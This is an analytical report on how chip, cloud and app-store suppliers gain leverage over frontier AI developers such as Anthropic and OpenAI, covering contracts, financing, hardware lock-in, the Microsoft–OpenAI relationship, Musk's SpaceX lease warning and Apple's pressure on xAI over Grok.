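Delivery dates and penalties can limit this power, if the developer can negotiate them. Anthropic can cancel Microsoft capacity that arrives late, which gives Microsoft a reason to deliver on time. Cancelling would save Anthropic money, but Anthropic would still have to find the compute elsewhere.

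Deliberate favouritism is hard to tell from an ordinary shortage. For instance, Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late. Among smaller suppliers, Nscale has promised only its best efforts to obtain financing, and Anthropic's commitment to Lambda shrinks by $34.9 billion if Lambda can't secure a lease on its data centre.

dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reports that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft because they increasingly saw it as a competitor. This is weak evidence of favouritism. It relies on other reports about a leaked prospectus and gives no example of a provider holding capacity back. Google and Microsoft were also selling Anthropic more compute at the time. Between the September draft and the 2 November filing,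 Google's minimum rose by about $10 billion and Microsoft's by $13.5 billion.

Suppliers also have commercial reasons to serve competing developers. Microsoft built much of its AI strategy around OpenAI, but selling to Anthropic lets it benefit whichever company does better, as Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) points out. Microsoft is therefore less likely to refuse Anthropic altogether, and it would lose less if either customer left.

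### Price and renewal

Suppliers can raise prices when a contract ends or when a developer needs more than it ordered. Anthropic's contracts with the three big clouds run until 2033 or later, but they don't necessarily protect it from price rises, because a promise to spend a minimum amount doesn't by itself fix the hourly price of using a chip.

For now, Anthropic is most exposed when it buys extra capacity at short notice. Its compute and infrastructure costs rose 77% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while revenue rose 47%. Compute cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents. Anthropic blamed short-term compute for most of the fall in its adjusted operating margin, from 19% to 15%.

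At third-quarter levels, a 10% rise in all of Anthropic's compute prices would cost it about $986 million a quarter, or nearly 6 cents per dollar of revenue. Suppliers couldn't easily impose such a rise because most of the capacity is under long contracts. But a single supplier could charge a lot for extra capacity if the others had none. Anthropic would then have to pay, cut back on research or turn customers away.

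### Loans and guarantees

Some suppliers also help developers pay for equipment. Amazon has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in $5 billion instalments, each tied to a milestone for computing capacity, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Google and AMD link some of their funding to Anthropic leasing or commissioning their equipment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. If Anthropic later decided against the hardware, it could lose the funding tied to it.

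Broadcom has made a larger offer, under which Anthropic can cover some of its lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The usual interest rate is 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost Anthropic an extra $1.7 billion a year. Broadcom could also get shares at a 15% discount to the market price.

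Broadcom's guarantee on Anthropic's leases, and similar backing from Google, also make borrowing from others cheaper. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that lenders trust these guarantees because Broadcom and Google have longer track records and more varied income than Anthropic. The guarantees support equipment that Broadcom and Google want to sell, so a developer that preferred a different chip might have to borrow on worse terms.

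This kind of pressure is strongest when a developer needs cash. Anthropic already had large reserves before it went public in November and raised about $81 billion more. It told investors that selling shares could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and funding sources.

### Chips and software that are hard to leave

A supplier gains power if its technology is difficult to replace. Developers tune their models to a particular chip and rely on its compiler, the program that turns their code into instructions the chip can run. This dependence builds up gradually, without the supplier threatening anyone, and it makes any threat the supplier does make more serious because the developer can't switch quickly.

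Mondaq distinguishes this technical dependence from contractual dependence. OpenAI renegotiated its agreement with Microsoft and gained more freedom to use other clouds, but a developer that has built its software around one chip can't remove that dependence by negotiating. Moving a finished model to different hardware to serve customers is somewhat easier than moving the training of new models.

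A chip ties a developer more closely to one cloud provider when fewer companies offer it. Trainium is Amazon's own design, so a developer that left Amazon would probably have to give up Trainium too. Many clouds rent out Nvidia's GPUs, so a developer that uses them can change cloud providers more easily but still depends on Nvidia. Google's TPUs are in between. Google is supplying TPUs for data centres that Anthropic is building in New York, Texas and elsewhere, according to The Indian Express, so Anthropic could keep using TPUs without renting space from Google.

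Developers can limit this dependence by keeping their software working on several kinds of chips, as Anthropic does, but then they have to pay engineers to do the same job more than once.

### What suppliers know about a developer

Cloud providers see information that a developer would normally hide from a competitor. A provider knows the developer's prices, as well as how much compute it has ordered and when, which gives the provider an idea of the developer's plans. When they negotiate over extra capacity, the provider may be able to tell how badly the developer needs it. Microsoft can see even more of OpenAI's information, because its contract gives it access to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032.

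Anthropic warned that cloud providers can see its pricing and commercial terms, and that this could influence how they allocate compute and how aggressively they sell its products. Reuters gives no example of a provider doing this. Confidentiality clauses could restrict what a provider's sales and AI teams share with each other, but a developer would find it hard to check that the teams complied. The information also helps a supplier over a long period, so there may be no single decision for the developer to challenge.

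### Marketplaces and app stores

Cloud marketplaces bring in almost half of Anthropic's revenue, so a provider could hurt the company considerably by promoting another model. The provider could give its own model a lower price or a more prominent listing, connect it more closely to its other services, or pay its sales staff more for selling it. Existing customers might stay with Claude for a while, but new ones would be more likely to choose the provider's model.

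Removing Claude from a supplier's cloud would have a faster effect. Customers would have to buy the model directly from Anthropic or through another cloud, and large companies might first need new security and purchasing approvals. Many of Anthropic's biggest customers aren't bound by long-term contracts, so they could switch to a competitor's model instead. Two customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, so losing either would significantly reduce its revenue.

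A provider that removed Claude would itself lose its fee on every sale, and customers who really wanted Claude could move some of their other business to a rival cloud. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude, so if one of them acted alone, it would mostly help the other two. A provider has much more to gain from quietly favouring its own model than from removing Claude.

Apple and Google have similar power over phone apps, because they review apps and updates and can reject or remove those that break their rules. Removal stops new downloads and updates through the store, but people who already have the app can usually keep using it, at least for a time. Users can also open the chatbot in a web browser. Anthropic made only about 17% of its 2025 revenue from subscriptions and sells many of those outside app stores, so removal would hurt it less than a developer with more consumer business,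 such as OpenAI.

### Nvidia and the allocation of chips

Nvidia's power over developers comes from deciding who gets new chips and where to invest, and from how well its software works. It doesn't host the developers' models, so it can't turn them off and has no acceptable use policy for a cloud customer to break. Once Nvidia has delivered a GPU to a data centre, it has little say over which developer uses the chip.

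Chip allocation usually affects a developer indirectly, because Nvidia divides a limited supply of its newest chips among cloud providers and other large buyers, which rent them to developers. If one cloud provider has to wait, its customers have to wait too or find another provider. The delay could last months, and it would do the most harm when the new chips were much better than the previous generation.

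The Indian Express puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 92%. Nvidia's share of the world's computing power is far lower in Epoch AI's data, probably because Epoch AI includes the chips that Google and Amazon make for their own data centres. Developers have more choice than the 92% figure suggests if they can use those chips, and less if they rely on Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA.

The best-known accusation of retaliation came from Jonathan Ross, then chief executive of the chip start-up Groq, who told the Wall Street Journal in February 2024 that customers were afraid Nvidia would delay their orders if it found out they were talking to other chipmakers. Ross was trying to sell a rival product and didn't identify a customer that Nvidia had punished. Later that year, news organisations reported that US antitrust officials were looking into whether Nvidia penalised buyers who also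 used other suppliers' chips.

Nvidia denies favouring or punishing customers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly. In response to the antitrust reports, Nvidia said that it won business on merit and that customers were free to choose other products. In September 2025, when it announced plans to invest in OpenAI, it said that its investments wouldn't affect supply to other customers.

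Anthropic is a useful test of these denials. It has publicly criticised Nvidia for selling chips to China, and it has been moving work to Amazon's and Google's chips. Nvidia nevertheless agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, as part of a deal for Anthropic to rent Nvidia-powered capacity from Microsoft. Anthropic has since arranged to rent more Nvidia chips from SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda. Nvidia clearly hasn't cut Anthropic off, but an outsider would find it much harder to detect a few weeks' delay in a delivery to one of Anthropic's cloud providers.

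## Have suppliers used their position to change developers' conduct?

Suppliers have changed AI developers' conduct, mostly for commercial reasons. For years, Microsoft's contracts determined where OpenAI could buy compute and sell its models, and in 2023 Microsoft helped reverse the firing of OpenAI's chief executive. Suppliers have rarely made a developer's product safer. The best-documented case of this involves Apple, which gives developers access to customers but doesn't supply compute.

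### The 2019 deal between Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI started as a nonprofit research lab and couldn't afford the computers it wanted. Its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft that "if there is no funding, there is no big computer," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

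Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. In their announcement, quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2026), the companies also promised to build AI supercomputers together on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

It isn't clear how many other options OpenAI had. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that nobody else was willing to fund the lab, but Microsoft was a defendant and had a reason to present itself as the only willing funder. Early emails show Microsoft worrying that OpenAI would leave for Amazon and criticise Azure, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*. OpenAI could probably have found another cloud provider, but perhaps not one that would also provide a billion dollars.

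The deal also affected one of OpenAI's safety promises. OpenAI's charter committed it to stop competing with another safety-minded project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building human-level AI first. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, put this "merge-and-assist" promise at the top of a list of safety demands, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to it. As the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes this account from a New Yorker investigation, including Amodei's view that the provision betrayed most of the charter. Altman told the magazine he didn't remember their argument about it.

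OpenAI could no longer keep the promise in its charter without Microsoft's permission, so a commercial term limited a safety commitment without either company having to argue about safety. Microsoft may simply have been protecting its money, since investors often ask for a say over mergers. OpenAI has never tried to merge with a rival under the charter, and nobody knows whether Microsoft would have objected.

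Microsoft's own dependence grew as it built products on OpenAI's models. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, Nadella wrote in an email that he didn't want it to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft's software for its personal computers, and Microsoft became the more powerful company. GeekWire reports that Nadella testified Microsoft couldn't build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it diverted scarce computing resources from its own AI teams. He called the result "a massive dependency on OpenAI".

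### Who decides when AGI has arrived?

OpenAI originally planned to license only its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If OpenAI built AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when that had happened.

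The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave OpenAI some leverage, because declaring AGI would cut Microsoft off from technology it had paid for. The clause also left a lot to judgement, since people could disagree about which work is economically valuable and whether a system outperforms humans at it.

OpenAI and Microsoft adopted a more concrete test in 2023. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces it to documents that the news site The Information described in 2024. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI therefore couldn't shut Microsoft out by pointing to a scientific breakthrough unless it could also plausibly argue that the system could earn enough to pay Microsoft and the other early investors in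 full.

In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI would no longer have the final decision (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also gained rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including those developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Verification by the panel would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods, but Microsoft could have kept using the models.

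Microsoft and OpenAI said in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later, they removed most of what was left of the AGI clause in their agreement. Under the earlier agreement, OpenAI could have stopped paying Microsoft once it reached AGI, as Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights* explains. The payments now continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" in Microsoft's words.

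OpenAI had clearly changed course, since it had first promised to keep AGI out of the deal. Dependence on Microsoft's compute only partly explains the change. By October 2025, OpenAI already had its contract with Oracle, but it needed Microsoft's support to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The new agreement with Microsoft allowed that restructuring to go ahead. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, observes that Microsoft appeared to have won substantial concessions in return. Microsoft's power here came largely from its role as an investor.

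Selling compute doesn't automatically give a supplier rights like these. Mondaq notes that Anthropic hasn't given Amazon comparable rights to its technology. Anthropic was also never tied to a single cloud the way OpenAI was in 2019.

### Altman's firing and return

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had invested or pledged about $13 billion by then, but it learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. It had also just begun widely releasing AI assistants built on OpenAI's models for Word, Excel and its other office software.

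Microsoft's executives considered supporting the interim chief executive, pressing for Altman's return and a new board by using the money they had promised but not yet paid, or hiring Altman and his colleagues. By 18 November, Microsoft's lawyers were preparing paperwork for a new company to house OpenAI's departing staff, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. The next day, Nadella offered Altman and Greg Brockman a new research lab at Microsoft.

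Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. The board gave way on 21 November, and three of the four directors who had approved the firing left.

Nadella's motives were mainly commercial. He told the court that he wanted to reassure customers and to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

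The staff revolt at OpenAI might have succeeded without Microsoft, because a lab that loses nearly all its researchers isn't worth much. But the employees needed somewhere to go together, and Microsoft was unusually well placed to take them. With its data centres and its licence to OpenAI's technology, a new lab could have continued much of the same work. A rich investor without a cloud business couldn't have promised that. Microsoft doesn't seem to have threatened to cut off OpenAI's compute, and it may never have needed to mention the investment money it hadn't yet paid.

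Microsoft also influenced the choice of OpenAI's new directors. Altman and other OpenAI insiders asked for Nadella's opinion, and he objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. Neither joined the board, but Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he suggested, did in March 2024. Nadella testified that OpenAI could have ignored him. Microsoft also received a non-voting board seat, but gave it up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

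This commercial intervention may have affected safety. California Insider reported that directors cited concerns about safety protocols among their reasons for firing Altman, although OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff at the time that safety practices weren't the cause. OpenAI had given its nonprofit board the power to replace the chief executive so that the board could put the mission ahead of profit. When the board used that power, OpenAI's largest investor and only major cloud provider backed Altman.

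### How Microsoft gave up exclusivity

The firing also made Microsoft more cautious about OpenAI. Altman had asked for billions of dollars more in autumn 2023, and Nadella was initially willing but reconsidered after the board fired Altman, according to The New York Times' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s Close Partnership Shows Signs of Fraying*. OpenAI now had a reason to find other suppliers, but it couldn't do so freely until Microsoft loosened its contract, which happened in three steps.

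| Date | What Microsoft gave up | What Microsoft got |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The exclusive right to supply new capacity | A right of first refusal on that capacity, and a large new Azure order |
| October 2025 | The right of first refusal, and exclusive hosting of some products | $250 billion of Azure orders, rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, and freedom to pursue AGI without OpenAI |
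| April 2026 | Its exclusive licence, its remaining exclusivity on sales, and an uncapped share of revenue | Payments through 2030 even if AGI arrives, no more revenue-share payments to OpenAI, and first release of OpenAI's products on Azure |

Microsoft had a right of first refusal on OpenAI's orders for computing capacity, which let it keep competitors out of the deals it wanted. OpenAI could buy elsewhere only the capacity that Microsoft declined to provide. Microsoft gave up this right in October 2025, and OpenAI signed its contract with Amazon the following month.

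The October agreement also loosened restrictions on what OpenAI could sell. Azure kept its exclusive right to host the API, which connects other companies' software to OpenAI's models, for all but US national security customers. OpenAI could offer its other products on any cloud. It could also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met certain capability criteria. Microsoft didn't explain the criteria, so it's hard to know whether they were meant to prevent misuse or to protect sales.

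At the same time, OpenAI loosened its restrictions on Microsoft, which could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. OpenAI had been restricting its supplier's research, much as it later restricted which competitors Cerebras could serve.

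The last step followed a dispute over OpenAI's deal with Amazon. In February 2026, Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI said it planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. Microsoft suggested that it might contest the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). In April, Microsoft gave up the exclusivity that had prevented Amazon and other clouds from offering OpenAI's models directly.

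OpenAI's growing list of suppliers probably helped here, because Microsoft could no longer withhold enough computing to hurt OpenAI. But Microsoft also had a financial reason to give way, because it owned a large stake in OpenAI. A lawsuit that scared off customers or investors would have cost Microsoft money, and it would benefit from OpenAI's sales through Amazon.

Microsoft could originally control where OpenAI bought its computing. By 2026 it had exchanged most of that control for money and long-term access to the technology, and it still did well out of the exchange. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and GeekWire cites a report that the new cap on these payments is $38 billion. If the percentage applies to all of OpenAI's revenue, the payments would reach the cap after $190 billion of sales ($38 billion ÷ 0.20).

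### The joint safety board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI also ran a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models. In October 2023, Microsoft told the UK government that the two companies had defined capability thresholds for these reviews. According to Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies*, a model that reached a threshold would need a review before its first release or its use in another product. This is the closest any cloud provider and frontier developer are known to have come to jointly supervising model releases.

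Microsoft, the supplier, committed the best-known breach of the process. In 2022, before GPT-4's public release, it tested the model, then OpenAI's newest, on users of its Bing search engine in India. It did so without the joint board's clearance, and OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026).

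OpenAI's directors didn't hear about the breach through official channels. An employee asked one of them, Tasha McCauley, about "the breach" as she was leaving a board meeting. Altman had just spent hours briefing the directors and hadn't mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that former employees raised the matter publicly in 2024 and that Microsoft denied it. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India.

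The New Yorker's account establishes that Microsoft bypassed the review, but not why OpenAI let the matter drop. OpenAI may have been afraid to upset Microsoft, which in 2022 was its only major cloud provider and was about to give it another $10 billion. But Altman may have thought the test was harmless, or wanted it to succeed. OpenAI may have had no practical way to stop Microsoft, which ran Bing on its own servers.

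The board may have worked better on other occasions. Its decisions aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it ever delayed a model or made either company change one. The Indian test shows a conflict of interest in this arrangement. Microsoft was selling products based on OpenAI's models and trying to catch up with Google in search, so it had its own reasons to release the models quickly.

### Musk's warning to Anthropic

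Elon Musk has made the most explicit public claim to supplier power over a model's behaviour. He called Anthropic "evil" in February 2026, but in May SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic its Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Musk wrote on X that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff, asking how they made sure Claude was good for humanity, and was impressed. He added that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that were "taking the right steps", but reserved "the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) gives the full statement.

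No contract term behind it has been confirmed. The companies didn't include it in their press release, and *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the contract did. SpaceX argued in June that it didn't have to file the agreement publicly, so outsiders can't check the full text. SpaceX may not need such a clause anyway, because it has the right to leave the lease without a reason.

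Musk didn't define harm to humanity or name anyone else who would judge it. Willison assumed Musk would decide and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Gene Munster, an investor Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years. He was less worried about the provision than about Musk's history of changing his mind.

SpaceX had strong commercial reasons for the lease, whatever Musk thought of Claude. xAI had built Colossus 1 to train its Grok models, but had moved training to a newer site, and Grok didn't have enough users to use the old one's full capacity. SpaceX was also about to sell shares to the public and wanted a well-known cloud customer. Anthropic badly needed capacity because it had planned for tenfold growth and was growing at an annual rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

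There is no public sign that Anthropic changed a model or a safety policy in response. Its leaders did explain their safety practices to Musk before the deal, so the prospect of a lease may have given them a reason to justify those practices to a supplier. Anthropic later also booked capacity at the newer site, Colossus 2, so if it took the warning seriously, it still considered the extra compute worth the risk.

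### Apple's threat to remove Grok

Apple's pressure on xAI in January 2026 produced a clearer result. People on the social network X had been using Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until Musk dealt with the problem, according to *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office.

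Apple left the apps in the App Store but privately pressured their developers. It later described this in a letter to the senators, which NBC News obtained and MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026) quotes. Apple reviewed new versions of both apps and decided that X had largely fixed its violations but Grok hadn't. It rejected the Grok update and warned that it could remove the app if xAI didn't make further changes. Apple approved a later version after xAI did so.

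Apple's rejection of a specific update from xAI is good evidence of influence. xAI presumably considered the version it submitted adequate, but after Apple refused that version, xAI went further. Public anger can't fully explain the further changes, because it was already pushing xAI to act before the refusal.

Other pressures probably contributed, though. The European Commission opened an investigation of X over Grok, according to Feedbagel's *Apple Threatened to Remove Grok AI App*, and xAI repeatedly changed Grok's moderation during this period. The main account of Apple's role also comes from Apple, which was writing to senators who had criticised it for doing too little, so it may have overstated its toughness.

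Apple got xAI to change Grok enough to satisfy its reviewers, but users could easily bypass some of the new moderation measures, according to MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026). Apple's approval therefore doesn't show that Grok had stopped producing sexualized images.

Much less is known about Google. The senators made the same request to both companies, but no account comparable to Apple's letter has emerged to show what, if anything, Google demanded of xAI or whether xAI changed anything in response. Google may have pressed xAI privately, relied on Apple's intervention or done nothing.

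xAI was exposed to Apple even though it ran its own data centres. Apple also had an easier task than a supplier worried about, say, a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. The images were already a public scandal and probably illegal in many cases, and reviewers could look for them directly. A cloud provider that wanted more testing for dangerous capabilities would have to defend a much less settled standard.

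### Do developers comply before anyone asks?

Apple's threat stayed private for about three months. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* notes that it became known only through the letter to the senators. Suppliers may have made other demands that nobody has disclosed, so a list of public disputes probably understates their influence.

A developer could also drop a plan before its supplier objects, which is consistent with Emerson's account of power. The supplier would then have made no threat that could leak. But if both quarrels and their absence count as evidence of leverage, no evidence could show that leverage is weak.

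Internal documents could show whether developers defer to suppliers before the suppliers demand anything. Musk's lawsuit made many of Microsoft's and OpenAI's emails and messages public, and GeekWire reviewed more than 200 court documents for one account of the relationship. The closest example is probably in the messages about OpenAI's new directors. Altman and his colleagues asked for Nadella's views before choosing, and avoided the people he opposed. But Nadella had just helped Altman get his job back, so they may have been consulting an ally as much as deferring to a supplier.

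Court documents are also a selective sample, because lawyers in this case were looking for evidence about OpenAI's nonprofit mission and Microsoft's money. To show unseen compliance on safety, researchers would need records in which staff gave the supplier's likely reaction as a reason the developer changed or abandoned a plan. Even those records would miss plans that employees never proposed because they assumed the answer would be no.

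Researchers could also look at whether a developer's conduct changes when it becomes less dependent on a supplier. If OpenAI had been holding back to please Microsoft, it should have behaved differently after the contracts loosened. Its quick move to Amazon in November 2025 doesn't settle whether it had been holding back, because the earlier contract had openly limited such deals. Conduct that the contract didn't cover, such as how long OpenAI tests a model before release, would be a better measure.

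The comparison would need another developer whose dependence had stayed roughly the same. Suppose OpenAI's average testing period grew by three weeks after April 2026, while the other developer's grew by two. OpenAI's new freedom could reasonably explain only the extra week, because something else was probably lengthening testing at both companies. Even a careful comparison would leave a lot of doubt, because there are so few frontier developers and so much is changing at each of them.

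It would also require knowing what the supplier wanted beforehand. Commercial preferences are often obvious. Microsoft, for example, didn't want OpenAI's models on Amazon's cloud. Suppliers have said much less about how developers should test or release their models. Unseen compliance is therefore more plausible on commercial questions than on safety, where a developer would often have to guess what its supplier wanted.

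Developers have sometimes openly defied their suppliers, which is the best evidence that they don't routinely give way in advance. OpenAI agreed its February 2026 deal with Amazon despite Microsoft's objections, and Anthropic criticised Nvidia's chip sales to China while relying on Nvidia's chips. Neither seems to have suffered a serious penalty. OpenAI's board deliberately hid its plan to fire Altman in 2023 from Microsoft, which a board used to deferring to its supplier would be unlikely to do. However, that board lost the dispute, and a future board might well contact Microsoft first.

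## How far does a developer's own compute free it from suppliers?

How much independence a developer gains from having its own compute depends on which parts of the supply chain it controls. Controlling its own data centres protects it from a cloud provider suspending its service or refusing to renew a contract. It still has to buy chips and electricity, and it usually has to borrow the money to pay for them.

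### Degrees of control

| What the developer has | Who loses leverage | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud capacity | Nobody | The cloud provider and everyone who supplies it |
| A long lease on dedicated cloud capacity | The cloud provider, in part | The cloud provider, as operator, and everyone who supplies it |
| Its own or leased chips in someone else's building | The cloud provider | Landlord, chip designer, chip factory, memory maker, power company, lender |
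| A self-built data centre | The landlord | Chip designer, chip factory, memory maker, power company, lender |
| A self-designed chip | The outside chip designer, for work the new chip can do | Chip factory, memory maker, power company, lender, and usually a design partner |

A long lease on dedicated capacity stops a cloud provider from offering the same machines to someone else. But the provider still runs them and could cut the developer off, even if doing so broke the contract.

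A developer's dependence on suppliers falls most when it puts its own or leased chips in someone else's building. The landlord provides space, cooling and power, but has little control over the computing. Landlords rarely sell AI models, so they usually have no product of their own to favour. A developer that builds its own data centre doesn't need a landlord, but it needs much more money and often has to wait years.

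A developer can design its own chip without owning a building, as OpenAI has done. This makes it less dependent on Nvidia, but it still needs a factory to make the chip, and almost every AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside the processor. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have sold their HBM capacity through 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU*. A developer with its own chip has to compete with Nvidia for this memory.

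The remaining suppliers can hurt a developer at different speeds. A chip designer or manufacturer can delay the next data centre but can't easily stop the machines in the current one. A lender has little power until the developer misses a payment or needs another loan. A power company could shut a site down immediately, but utilities generally have to serve customers who pay. A long wait for a connection is the more realistic problem. A developer that controls its machines could keep working through a dispute with most of its suppliers, but it would gradually fall behind its competitors.

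### Anthropic's data-centre programme

Anthropic has begun leasing equipment for dedicated data centres through a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. Outside partners find the land, secure the power and run the buildings, while Anthropic leases the compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

Anthropic will therefore control much more than it owns. In the first half of 2026, it spent $482 million on property and equipment, about 5% of its compute bill. By the end of June, it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started yet (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

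The first Anthropic Direct site opened in 2026, but much of Anthropic's other dedicated capacity has yet to be delivered. For example, Cape Fear Advisors found a 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts that the data-centre company TeraWulf will deliver at a Kentucky campus during 2027 and 2028.

Anthropic Direct should make Anthropic less dependent on the big cloud providers, but it makes Broadcom more important. Anthropic's Broadcom-related equipment leases come to about $161 billion. A separate company that bought TPUs and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of it.

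Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, reports that Anthropic acknowledged that Broadcom's offer to lend it up to $42 billion towards its rent creates potential conflicts of interest. Broadcom has a reason to keep Anthropic on its equipment, even if another chip would work better.

The loan could also grow quickly. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the 9% interest compounds instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at once, it would owe about $64.6 billion after five years ($42 billion × 1.09⁵), assuming yearly compounding and no conversion into shares.

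Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom run for five years, but some of its power and data-centre contracts run for 20. Anthropic will probably have to arrange new chips about three times during a 20-year contract, while it goes on paying for the site. This is the hold-up problem again, because a chip supplier could ask for more if it knew that its customer had an expensive building to fill.

Anthropic has some protection because it usually commits to the building before the chips. It can also run its models on four families of chips, so Broadcom would have to compete with Nvidia, AMD and perhaps Amazon for the next lease.

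### OpenAI's Stargate sites and its own chip

OpenAI's data-centre programme, Stargate, also relies heavily on other companies' property. At its New Mexico site, which is still under construction, Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI will use. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will have the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s by the end of 2028, nearly three times as many as OpenAI had worldwide at the end of 2025.

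Another Stargate site, in Shackelford County, Texas, involves at least two suppliers. Vantage Data Centers is building the campus, and VoltaGrid will supply electricity from on-site gas engines. VoltaGrid's first permit covered less than half of the power the campus needs. In November the company received a permit for 2,582 megawatts, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*.

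VoltaGrid's permit was well timed, because Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had promised to pause data-centre permits until the state had new safeguards but said she couldn't stop projects that already had permits. On-site power lets a developer avoid waiting for the grid, but the company that runs the plant still needs the state's permission.

OpenAI has even larger plans elsewhere. It has leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (reported in August by Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). It also plans to spend $30 billion on a 3.2-gigawatt site in Georgia (Collins, 2026, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*). That is about $9 billion per gigawatt, which probably wouldn't cover the chips.

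OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, makes the company less dependent on Nvidia, but only for inference, which means running a finished model for users. OpenAI developed the chip with Broadcom and reported that it handled 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per kilowatt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. The comparison used three open models and didn't include Vera Rubin, the newer Nvidia platform that OpenAI has ordered.

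OpenAI's Jalapeño chip can't train models, so OpenAI still needs other chips for that. By October, OpenAI was deploying Jalapeño internally with AMD host processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts*. OpenAI plans to expand to gigawatt scale with data-centre partners, so even its own chips will often run in facilities owned by others.

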